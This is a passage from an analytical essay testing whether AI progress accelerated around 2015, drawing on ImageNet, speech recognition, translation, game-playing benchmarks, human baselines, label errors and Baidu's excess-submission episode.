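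| Date of results | Days since previous results | Points per year | Cut per year | Added pictures per mistake, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2012 | 353 | 9.7 | 37% | 2.3 |
| 14 November 2013 | 397 | 4.3 | 27% | 2.2 |
| 18 August 2014 | 277 | 6.7 | 53% | 8.6 |
| 10 December 2015 | 479 | 2.4 | 38% | 9.9 |
| 26 September 2016 | 291 | 0.7 | 20% | 6.8 |
| 17 July 2017 | 294 | 0.9 | 30% | 13.6 |

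On the proportional scale, the rise in the rate of improvement from 2014 to 2015 becomes a clear fall, from 53 percent a year to 38, almost the same as the rate in AlexNet's year. The choice of date isn't responsible, because counting from one submission deadline to the next gives 39 percent for 2015. Most of the doubling in the yearly gain in pictures per mistake also disappears, since the gain rises only from 8.6 to 9.9. Pictures per mistake is still the only scale that offers some support for acceleration, because its yearly gain was largest in 2017, after a dip in 2016.

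Google's 4.8 percent error rate from March 2015 divides the long interval roughly in half. Errors fell at about 43 percent a year in the seven months before that score and about 33 percent a year in the nine months after it. These rates are rough because the March score didn't come from the contest and its exact date is uncertain, but they don't suggest that progress sped up during 2015.

The number of entries also grew, from 29 in 2012 to 157 in 2015 and 172 in 2016, by Park and colleagues' count. The proportional cut in errors from one contest to the next rose from 36 to 46 percent as entries increased more than fivefold, then fell to 16 percent as entries increased again. Entries are a crude measure of effort, since a team could submit several versions of one system, but the counts make it hard to argue that each unit of effort was producing more progress than before.

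Clark's own figure of about 5 percent is weaker evidence still. Even Google's slightly better 4.8 percent is only 1.9 points below the 2014 winner's error rate, a cut of 28 percent, or 5.8 more pictures per mistake. The gains in 2014 were 5.1 points, 43 percent and 6.5 pictures. The image-recognition result printed beside Dean's remark therefore implies a smaller gain than the year before on all three scales. The contest result that could have supported Dean, at least before any correction for dates, came out two days later.

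## What did the ImageNet error rate and the human comparison measure?

Clark wrote that an error rate of about 5 percent was roughly equal to a human's. The human figure, 5.1 percent, comes from one person, who labelled 1,500 test pictures after practising on 500 others. It depends on both how well people see and how well that person had learned ImageNet's categories. If someone else had labelled the pictures, the date when machines matched the human error rate could have been several years earlier or later.

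### One annotator and 1,500 pictures

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test picture next to the list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The annotator could scroll through the list or search it, and picked five categories. This took about a minute per picture on average, but identifying a dog breed or monkey species could take several minutes. Untrained people often missed the right answer because they didn't know it was on the list, so the organisers used two people who practised first.

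The table gives their results, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published counts. In the last row, a picture counts as correct if either annotator got it right.

| Who labelled | Pictures | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures | First contest with a lower winning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator with 500 practice pictures | 1,500 | 5.1% (4.1 to 6.3) | 6.8% (5.6 to 8.2) | 2015 |
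| Annotator with 100 practice pictures | 258 | 12.0% (8.6 to 16.6) | 5.8% (3.6 to 9.4) | 2013 |
| Either of the two | 204 | 2.4% (1.1 to 5.6) | 4.9% (2.7 to 8.8) | 2017 |

The better-trained annotator beat GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance. Russakovsky and colleagues give a one-sided p-value of 0.022 for the difference, from a test that treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. But the annotator and GoogLeNet labelled the same pictures, so a better test uses only the pictures that one got right and the other got wrong. The annotator was right on 72 of these and GoogLeNet on 46, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

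The claims of early 2015 that machines had overtaken people had much weaker support. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which reported Microsoft's 4.94 percent, called this the first published result to surpass humans on the task, and Microsoft announced that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" at it. The margin was less than 0.2 percentage points, well within the sampling error. The standard error of an error rate *p* measured on *n* pictures is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.57 points for the human figure. Google's 4.8 percent was also well within the sampling error. The first contest result clearly below the human figure was Microsoft's 3.57 percent in December, which was 2.6 standard errors lower. "Roughly equal" was therefore a fair description when Clark wrote, at least for this annotator. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* also cautioned that its result didn't mean machine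 vision was better than human vision in general.

These intervals only account for chance in the choice of pictures, but the choice of person affects the error rate more. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports tests of five people without training, whose error rates ranged from 11 to 26 percent, with a median of 19 percent. They were not a random sample, and they had no time limit. AlexNet had already done better than their median in 2012. If the combined figure of 2.4 percent is used as the human error rate instead, AI did not pass humans until 2017. That comparison favors the humans, though, because two people could make up to ten guesses between them, while GoogLeNet had only five.

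*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger experiment, which gives an even later date for when systems matched people. It compared five trained people with a wide range of systems, after a year of work that included marking every valid category in 40,000 pictures. Only the newest systems, from 2020, matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, human accuracy was still 4 percent higher than the best system's.

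The annotator and GoogLeNet also tended to fail on different kinds of pictures. Of GoogLeNet's 102 mistakes on the 1,500 pictures, Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 22 to small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand. They attribute another 13 to photo filters and 6 to drawings, toys or other abstract versions of the object. None of the annotator's 76 mistakes are attributed to these causes. The annotator's most common mistake was confusing similar animals, which happened 28 times, compared with 7 for GoogLeNet. Both had trouble with pictures that contained several objects.

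Another 18 of the human mistakes happened because the annotator didn't think of the right category. Without those, the human error rate would have been 3.9 percent, lower than any that companies published in early 2015. Software would probably also have taken longer to beat the human error rate if the contest had included fewer dog breeds and more photos of cluttered kitchens.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

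The test labels were secret, but the evaluation server returned a score for each submission, from which a team could learn something about the test. The organisers therefore allowed only two submissions a week. On 19 May 2015, ImageNet announced that one group had created several accounts to get around the limit.

On 2 June, ImageNet named the group as a team from Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, more than 40 of them within five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 in that time. By May, the team's paper, *Deep Image*, was claiming an error rate of 4.58 percent, lower than Google's 4.82 percent, and results "exceeding the human recognition performance". The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's, and asked it not to use the server or enter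 the contest for 12 months, which included the 2015 contest.

Ren Wu apologised for the team and called what had happened a mistake. He later argued, according to AIwire (2015), that the limit applied to each person, so the paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions in total. Even so, that would allow only ten submissions a week, far fewer than the team made in those five days in March. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu's own inquiry found a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that the company dismissed a member of the team, whom it did not name.

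The organisers said a team could benefit from extra submissions by entering many nearly identical systems and reporting the best score, or by using the test scores to decide what to build next.

The gain from reporting the best score is easy to estimate. Suppose a team has *K* versions of a system, all with a true error rate of 4.8 percent. On 100,000 pictures, each score has a standard error σ of 0.068 points. The lowest score will then be below the true rate by about

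*m* × σ × √(1 − ρ)

on average, where *m* is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution (2.23 for 48 draws and 2.75 for 200), and ρ is the correlation between the scores of different versions. Similar systems tend to fail on the same pictures, so ρ is probably high.

| Submissions | Lowest score if ρ = 0 | Lowest score if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.80% | 4.80% |
| 48 | 4.65% | 4.75% |
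| 200 | 4.61% | 4.74% |

Submitting many times and reporting the best result lowers the reported error without improving the system. The effect is small here because the test is large. Even with no correlation between submissions, 200 of them would lower the error by 0.19 percentage points, which is less than Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google, and a team could have achieved most of that reduction within the rules. With 1,500 test pictures, 200 submissions could have lowered the error by 1.5 points.

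The calculation leaves out the other advantage, using test scores to guide development, which could be larger and is much harder to estimate. There is no good way to tell how much of Baidu's lead was real. Discarding its result changes little about the picture of progress in 2015, since Google and Microsoft had reached nearly the same error rate and the December contest produced a much lower one.

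### A rebuilt test

Other researchers also reused the same pictures, but more slowly. For years they kept the designs that did well on ImageNet and dropped those that didn't, so the whole field might have adapted to one set of photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test of 10,000 pictures. They collected photographs from Flickr that had been uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions.

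Every system did worse on the new test images. The best one's top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, so its error rate rose from about 4 to 10 percent. Recht and colleagues equate this drop with about five years of progress. When systems had only one guess, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

Adaptation to the old pictures is an unlikely cause of the lost accuracy. It should have affected the newest systems most, because researchers had been tuning designs on those pictures for longest, but those systems lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. Recht and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out adaptation that lowered every system's accuracy by the same amount.

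The researchers thought that the new pictures were simply a little harder, and tested this by varying how they chose them. At least ten workers had judged each candidate picture, so the researchers knew what share had selected it as an example of its category. They built one test to match the original pictures on this share, and another from the pictures that workers selected most often. Compared with the original test, average single-guess accuracy was 12 points lower on the matched test and 2 points higher on the other, although both used pictures from the same source and the researchers had removed incorrect ones from both. An ImageNet score therefore depends a good deal on how strictly the test's makers selected its pictures.

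The matching was itself flawed, because so few workers judged each picture that some pictures had a high share partly by luck and were harder than they seemed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. That makes the systems look less fragile than they did in 2019. But *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports that people were equally accurate on the old and new pictures, while every system did worse on the new ones. Shankar and colleagues concluded that direct comparisons of accuracy may overstate how good machines are.

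### How a low error is possible with wrong labels

Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on only about 5 of their 1,500 pictures, or 0.3 percent. But they were inspecting mistakes by the annotator and GoogLeNet, so they could easily have missed a wrong label that both had matched. Later checks of the validation pictures, which researchers use for tuning, found far more wrong labels.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, the most thorough of these relabelling efforts. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 validation pictures and marked every object that stood out. They judged about 12 percent of the original labels wrong. A third of the pictures had more than one valid label, and 3.8 percent contained nothing from the 1,000 categories. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and another labelled as a Saharan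 viper shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake.

The 12 percent figure is uncertain. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes an earlier relabelling of the same pictures, called ReaL, in which raters accepted or rejected suggested labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReaL with ReImageNet and found that, leaving out doubtful cases, 15.7 percent of the original labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1 percent according to ReImageNet. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 percent of the pictures. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), expert reviewers judged about 16 percent of labels wrong even among pictures that an automatic check had not flagged.

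A system's top-5 error can be lower than the share of wrong labels, because a wrong label produces an error only if it is missing from the system's five guesses. Microsoft's winning system had a top-5 error of 3.57 percent in the contest, while 12 percent of the labels in the validation set are wrong. The contest used different pictures, but the organisers had labelled both sets in the same way. If the contest labels were equally faulty, the system must have included the wrong label among its five guesses for at least 70 percent of the mislabelled pictures, since (12 − 3.57)/12 is 0.70. The error was also below 12 percent on the validation pictures themselves, where AI Impacts quotes 4.49 percent for a single Microsoft network.

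Five guesses help a great deal because a wrong label is often close to the right one. A system that cannot tell two desert snakes apart can list both. Systems also learn the labellers' habits. According to Volkov and colleagues, the search term that found a picture usually determined its label. If searches for "pier" often bring up bridges, a network trained on the results can learn to label some bridges as piers.

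ReImageNet's figures make it possible to check this for a single guess. The original label is wrong on 4,150 pictures that do contain a valid category. EVA-02, a network much newer than Microsoft's, matched the original label on 91.33 percent of all pictures with a valid category. Even if every correct answer it gave on the correctly labelled pictures matched the original label, about 1,370 matches must have come from the wrongly labelled ones. EVA-02 therefore gave the wrong label as its only guess on at least about a third of those 4,150 pictures, while random guessing would have done so on about four.

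Wrong labels matter more as systems improve. Guo ran 66 networks trained on ImageNet labels and found 1,892 validation pictures that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61 percent had wrong labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviews the remaining mistakes of a few top systems and finds that nearly half were not mistakes, and that 40 percent were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. These are single-guess results for later systems, so they don't establish the lowest possible error in the contest, but they make it more plausible that faulty labels held back the measured gains of 2016 and 2017.

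### When a lower score means better recognition

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) use a framework from psychological testing to examine what conclusions a benchmark score can support. They argue that a score supports a broader conclusion only together with further assumptions, which researchers should state and look for evidence against. Concluding from falling ImageNet errors that machines became better at recognising images in general requires three steps.

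- The score must hold for new pictures of the same kind. This requires a test that is large enough, is a random sample of such pictures and is independent of the systems.
- It must carry over to other image collections and other ways of scoring.
- The benchmark must represent the task itself, so the categories, the pictures and the scoring rule all have to be reasonable.

ImageNet's error rate is a fairly reliable measure of performance on the kind of pictures in its test set, since the set is large and years of reuse seem to have distorted the results little. It is a less reliable guide to performance on other pictures, because error rates can change sharply even on closely similar ones.

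Whether top-5 error measures recognition is partly a matter of judgement, and Freiesleben and Zezulka find it hard to defend. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a system that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan is marked correct. A system that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, Irish terrier, mailbox and street sign is marked wrong, even if the dog is sitting in a street. Another weakness is that each picture has only one official label, especially when it shows several things. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) finds that single-guess accuracy on the rebuilt test falls as the number of valid labels per picture rises.

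The ranking of systems mostly stayed the same in these checks. On the rebuilt test, Recht and colleagues found that AlexNet still ranked 64th and Microsoft's 152-layer network still ranked 21st. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite further studies in which systems kept nearly the same order on other image collections, including some gathered in quite different ways. They conclude that ImageNet is a reasonable guide to which system is better, but a poor guide to how often a system will be wrong on other images. The stable ranking is good evidence that the winners from 2012 to 2015 were real improvements, because a design that had merely learned the quirks of ImageNet would be unlikely to move ahead on so many other collections.

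The order of the systems isn't enough to show acceleration, because Dean's claim was about the size of the improvements from one system to the next, which can grow or shrink while the order stays the same. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports, for example, that the gains of later systems were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones.

In Recht and colleagues' results, single-guess accuracy on the new pictures was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. A straight line like this preserves the relative sizes of gains measured in points, so a slowdown in points on the old test would also be one on the new test. It doesn't preserve proportional cuts in the error rate. Between AlexNet and the 152-layer network, the single-guess error fell from 43.5 to 21.7 percent on the old pictures, a cut of 50 percent, and from 56 to 33 percent on the new ones, a cut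 of 41 percent. Equal cuts can also become unequal. Two successive cuts of 25 percent on the old pictures, from 40 to 30 and then to 22.5, become cuts of about 21 and 20 percent on the new ones. Proportional cuts are the best-suited scale for measuring the pace of research, but their size depends partly on which photographs the organisers happened to choose.

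## Did speech, translation, language and games improve faster too?

Deep learning brought a jump in speech recognition around 2011 and in translation in 2016, as well as in image recognition. But speech errors fell no faster after the middle of 2015 than just before, and the translation jump came too late for Clark's article. Several older language tests had no visible jump. The board game Go is the best candidate for faster progress around the end of 2015, but much of the gain may have come from more computers and more people.

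### Speech recognition

The usual measure is word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript and counts the substituted words (*S*), the deleted words (*D*) and the inserted words (*I*). If the reference has *N* words, then

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If somebody says "I was in the car" and the system writes "was in a car now", it has dropped "I", replaced "the" with "a" and added "now". That is three errors for five spoken words, an error rate of 60 percent.

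The standard test for recognizing conversational speech is a set of telephone calls from 2000, part of a collection called Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. It has 40 speakers and about 21,400 words. Researchers have kept using the same recordings, so the series of results is longer than ImageNet's. The last column of the table spreads each reduction in error evenly over the time since the previous result.

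| Date | Group | Word error rate | Cut per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Cambridge | 19.3% | – |
| May 2014 | IBM | 10.4% | 4% |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 23% |
| April 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | 19% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 23% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 12% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | 17% |
| June 2022 | Best published result | 4.3% | 3% |

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviews the early results. It also mentions error rates of 43 percent in 1995 and 15.2 percent in 2004, but those systems transcribed other recordings. Progress seems to have been quick in the late 1990s and slow for years afterwards.

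Deep learning reached this task a year before it reached ImageNet. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) used a deep network instead of the older statistical model to match sounds to units of speech. On a related set of calls, the error fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, a cut of about a third. At the average pace of 2000 to 2014, that would have taken nine years. Both systems were fairly simple and didn't adapt to individual speakers, so the comparison isolates the effect of the network but doesn't measure how much the best full systems gained. In the talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) put the cut at over 40 percent and called it "arguably the largest gain" from any single technology in the field.

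After the jump, errors fell 23 percent in the year to May 2015 and then an average of 20 percent a year over the next 17 months. Part of the 23 percent drop came from more training data, as IBM trained its 2014 system on about 300 hours of calls and its 2015 system on nearly 2,000. The rates for the shortest intervals are rough. *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016) reported the 6.6 percent error rate. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) then reported 6.2 percent, and Microsoft reached 5.8 percent about a month later.

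A harder test from the same evaluation, CallHome, consists of calls between friends and relatives. IBM's error rate on it fell from 19.1 to 14.1 percent in the year to May 2015, a cut of 26 percent. The best result then fell to 10.3 percent by March 2017, a decline of about 16 percent a year. Neither test shows progress speeding up after spring 2015.

Microsoft nevertheless claimed that its software had matched professional transcribers. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) compared the software's 5.8 percent error rate on Switchboard with 5.9 percent for the transcribers. They had added the test calls, without comment, to the weekly workload of Microsoft's transcription vendor. The two scores differ by about 21 words, far too few to show that either was better. At IBM, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment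 for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, using three transcribers who listened several times and a fourth who checked their work. The best of the three got 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome, where Microsoft's transcribers had got 11.3. The IBM group also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings, which makes the test easier for software.

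In May 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends and expected machines to reach human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. Microsoft announced 17 months later that its system had done so, but it used a different human benchmark. The forecast relied on an older estimate of human error, about 4 percent, which Microsoft said rests on a "personal communication". Microsoft's next system, described in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017), reached 5.1 percent, and the best published result was still 4.3 percent when *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) appeared. The researchers who achieved that result admitted tuning some settings on the test set. Against the original 4 percent, the forecast of a decade looks about right.

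Baidu's results from December 2015 look more dramatic. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes a large network that turns speech into text with far fewer hand-built parts than a conventional system. Baidu used 12 test sets to compare it with the company's own system from a year earlier.

| Type of speech | Older system | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News read aloud (1992 test) | 4.9% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
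| Audiobooks, harder set | 21.7% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| American and Canadian accents | 15.0% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Indian accents | 45.4% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Real background noise | 67.9% | 21.8% | 11.8% |

Across all 12 sets, the cut ranged from 27 to 68 percent. The median was 44 percent, about twice the yearly cut on Switchboard. The gains were mostly larger for accented and noisy speech, which the older system had handled badly. But comparing two systems covers only one interval, so these results can't show whether progress was accelerating.

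Baidu also tested how much more data improved accuracy by training the same network on random portions of its collection. Increasing the training data from 120 to 1,200 hours of speech cut the error on ordinary recordings by 53 percent, and increasing it from 1,200 to 12,000 hours cut the remaining error by 39 percent. If data were the only source of progress, a company would have to collect ten times as much for each new gain, and each gain would be somewhat smaller than the last.

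### Translation

Researchers usually score translation with BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human translation of the same text. The scoring program finds the share of the output's single words that also occur in the human version, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ for these shares,

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *B* is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human version, in which case it is a penalty below 1. A good translation that happens to use different words gets a poor score. Even an excellent translator would therefore score well below 100, and since nobody knows the real ceiling, there is no sensible way to convert BLEU into an error rate and measure proportional cuts. That leaves only points, and scores from different test texts aren't comparable.

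Until 2015 the strongest translation systems mostly used phrase tables. They split a sentence into short phrases, looked up likely translations in a large body of translated text, and assembled the results. Syntax-based systems also used grammatical structure. A neural system has one network that encodes the source sentence as lists of numbers and another that writes the translation word by word. At each step, the second network gives more weight to the relevant parts of the source.

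Rico Sennrich, a researcher at Edinburgh, collected his university's English-to-German translation scores on one fixed test. The table combines two sets of his slides, *Neural Machine Translation* (2016) and *NMT*, which is from a later talk.

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
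| 2017 | – | – | 26.0 |

Edinburgh's neural system was the worst of the three in 2015 and the best by 2.6 points a year later. Sennrich similarly described a neural system from Montreal as "competitive" in the yearly WMT translation contest in 2015 and Edinburgh's as "dominant" in 2016. This timing is consistent with Bengio's remark in July 2015 that deep learning had not yet revolutionized language processing.

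The jump looks smaller beside the longer record. The score of Edinburgh's best system of any kind rose by 0.6, 1.1, 2.7 and 1.3 points in successive years, and the last three gains, from 2014 to 2017, averaged 1.7 points a year. On an older test that Sennrich also cites, the best English-to-German system of 2007 scored 14.6 and a 2014 system scored 23.6, a gain of 1.3 points a year without neural networks. The two rates are only roughly comparable because the test texts differ. Still, neural translation may have restored an earlier pace more than it created a new one.

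Some reported gains were much larger. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, report improvements of 4.3 to 11.2 points over their own baseline systems. Gains of this kind measure how much a set of techniques adds to a baseline, while the best available score can improve by much less.

Google's switch to neural translation also came in 2016, and again most of the improvement fell between 2015 and 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports 41.16 points for English to French, against 37.0 for the best phrase-based system, and 26.30 against 20.7 for English to German. Another neural system had already reached 40.4 for French that year, so Google raised the French record by only 0.8 points. The best earlier neural result in Google's comparison was published in 2015 and scored 37.5, which is 0.5 points above the phrase-based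 system.

Google also asked people fluent in both languages to mark 500 translated sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For English to French, the phrase-based system averaged 3.87, the neural system 4.46 and human translators 4.82. The neural system closed 62 percent of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators, a bigger improvement than you would expect from the BLEU scores alone. An extra stage of training to improve a BLEU-like score raised BLEU by 0.8 points but did not raise the average mark, which slipped to 4.44.

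In a second test, on six language directions in Google's own product, the new system closed 58 to 87 percent of the gap between the old system and human translators. The raters' average marks rose by 6 to 15 percent. Constantin, in a survey published a few months later, misread the share of the gap closed as meaning that raters found the translations 60 to 87 percent better. For English to Spanish, the average mark rose from 4.89 to 5.43, and human translators got 5.50, so a small change in the human mark would have changed the share of the gap closed considerably.

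The raters also made mistakes. They gave a perfect 6 to one phrase-based translation in which Google's researchers found grammatical errors and a change of meaning. The neural system's translation of the same sentence turned "a dog walker" into a dog sled and got a 2. Averaged over several languages, the ratings are still good evidence of a jump in quality, but they compare systems at a single date and so can't show whether the yearly rate of improvement had changed.

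### Analogies, questions and paraphrases

Constantin also plotted scores from the Association for Computational Linguistics wiki for three older language tests. She looked in each for the kind of break in the trend that deep learning had caused in image and speech recognition.

- SAT analogies ask which pair of words has the same relation as a given pair. Accuracy rose in roughly a straight line until it matched that of the average US college applicant, and none of the systems used deep learning.
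- A question-answering test asks a system to pick the sentences that answer a question. Scores rose steadily apart from a jump around 2006. Neural networks entered in 2014 and did not clearly break from the best methods of 2013.
- Paraphrase identification asks whether two passages mean the same thing. Progress was steady for a decade, and the top system used matrix factorization, a method from outside deep learning.

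The question-answering series is the most informative of the three because it included neural systems, which stayed close to the trend. The analogy series can't show whether deep learning would have helped, because none of its results came from deep learning. There is also a selection effect, since only tests designed before deep learning became popular had a history long enough to plot. Those tests may have offered too little training data for large networks to show an advantage.

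Constantin was less sure about translation. She found that the top BLEU score for Arabic to English in the OpenMT contest fell from 48 in 2008 to about 40 in 2012. That drop is weak evidence about progress unless the test texts were equally difficult, and both contests came before neural translation. She speculated that deep learning might suit images and sounds better than symbols. Those doubts are now out of date, because large language models, which are deep networks trained on enormous amounts of text, outperform the older methods on most language tasks.

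### Atari games

DeepMind's Atari system, the subject of the Nature cover in February 2015, learns from the picture on the screen and the score. A convolutional network takes the picture and estimates, for each possible joystick action *a*, the total future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) from the current situation *s*. After each action, training moves that estimate towards

*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rule, called Q-learning, dates from 1989. The convolutional network allowed DeepMind to apply it to raw pictures across many games.

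Atari games award points on very different scales, so researchers express each result relative to a professional human tester:

relative score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human − random play)

If random play earns 100 points, the tester 1,100 and the program 1,600, the program's relative score is 150 percent. If the tester had earned only 200 points, the same program would get 1,500 percent. A few games on which the tester barely beat random play can therefore dominate an average.

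The published averages differ in this way. In March 2016, Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, put the median across games well above 100 percent and the mean at around 600 percent. He thought programs had been in the human range only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. He had also plotted Atari scores on a curve that looked exponential. Constantin replied that exponential growth in scores could be the same as steady progress on a rating scale like the one for chess. Her comparison is loose, since doubling an Atari score doesn't double a player's chance of winning. The deep-learning series also began only in 2013, and she found no earlier results to compare it with, so it can't show a change in the rate of progress.

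### Chess, Go and AlphaGo

Chess and Go players have ratings based on their results against each other. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again, so equal yearly gains in Elo are a reasonable definition of steady progress, much like equal steps in log error.

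The best chess programs improved steadily without deep learning. In Constantin's chart, their Elo ratings rose in a roughly straight line for years, apart from a jump in 2008 that she attributed to hardware. Giraffe, a deep-learning program that appeared in 2015, had a rating of 2412, about the level of the best programs of the late 1990s.

Go was harder for computers, and in October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five formal games. DeepMind didn't announce the result until January 2016, so Clark's article didn't draw on it, although Dean, a senior engineer at DeepMind's parent company, could have known about it. The president of the British Go Association called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength". AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves, using deep policy networks to pick out promising moves and a deep value network to estimate who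 is likely to win from a given position.

Brundage argued that AlphaGo's win was less sudden than it seemed. DeepMind had tested the program on different amounts of hardware, and its rating ranged from about 2200 to well over 3000. A gap of 800 points gives the stronger player odds of a hundred to one, so hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. By his estimate, the version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor was only slightly ahead of the best rivals. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program he knew of. AlphaGo also had a large collection of human games to learn from and a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two people working on its rival program. The growth in hardware was part of a wider trend. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the computing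 used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year.

This argument's main weakness is that extra hardware helps only if the program can make good use of it. Brundage acknowledged that nobody had run an older program such as Crazy Stone on a cluster of that size, so we don't know how much of the 800 points it would have gained. He also reported that AlphaGo's networks, even without search, played at least as well as the best existing programs. Faster searching can't easily explain that, though the networks' strength still depended partly on the hardware and human games used to train them. DeepMind removed the human games in October 2017 with a version that learned only by playing itself, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The new algorithms clearly mattered, but the published tests aren't enough to reliably separate their contribution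 from that of the hardware.

Several Go programs besides DeepMind's were improving faster at about the time Dean spoke. Brundage describes a slowdown in the best ranks on KGS, an online Go server, followed by a burst of progress in the weeks before DeepMind's announcement. Facebook's program gained two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly ranked higher still. Both used neural networks. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* dates the arrival of neural networks in computer Go to late 2014.

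The burst looks less unusual against a longer trend. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Even with DeepMind's money and computers, superhuman play came slightly later than Yamashita predicted, and the faster progress of 2015 and 2016 mostly made up for the slow years before it. His forecast may have been lucky, though, since AI Impacts quotes a warning that the early ratings are poor data.

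### The record by task

ImageNet was fairly typical of the tasks that deep learning transformed. The jumps in performance came in 2011 for speech, 2012 for photographs and 2016 for translation. Someone watching the whole field could have seen a breakthrough almost every year and concluded that progress was speeding up, even if no single task was improving faster than it had the year before.

| Task | Evidence | Pattern |
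|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Large cut in errors in 2012, no lasting rise in the rate around 2015 | Jump |
| Telephone speech (Switchboard) | Cut of about a third from deep networks in 2011, then about a fifth a year from 2014 to 2016 | Jump, then steady trend |
| Accented and noisy speech (Baidu) | Two systems, a year apart | Too little data |
| English-to-German translation | Neural systems went from worst to best between 2015 and 2016 | Jump, after Clark's article |
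| SAT analogies | Roughly straight line, no deep learning | Steady trend |
| Question answering | Jump around 2006, no break when neural networks entered in 2014 | Steady trend |
| Paraphrase identification | Steady for a decade, best system not a deep network | Steady trend |
| Atari games | No comparable results from before deep learning | Too little data |
| Chess | Roughly equal yearly gains, apart from a hardware jump in 2008 | Steady trend |
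| Go | Slowdown, then fast gains by several programs from late 2015 | Acceleration, partly from hardware and effort |

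## Do measures of the whole field show a change of pace around 2015?

No measure of the whole field shows a clear rise in the rate of progress around 2015. Combined benchmark scores grew at a fairly constant rate, and the computing used to train notable systems had already started to grow much faster by about 2010. A few companies did begin to train far larger systems near 2015, and most researchers who answered a 2016 survey thought progress had sped up during their careers.

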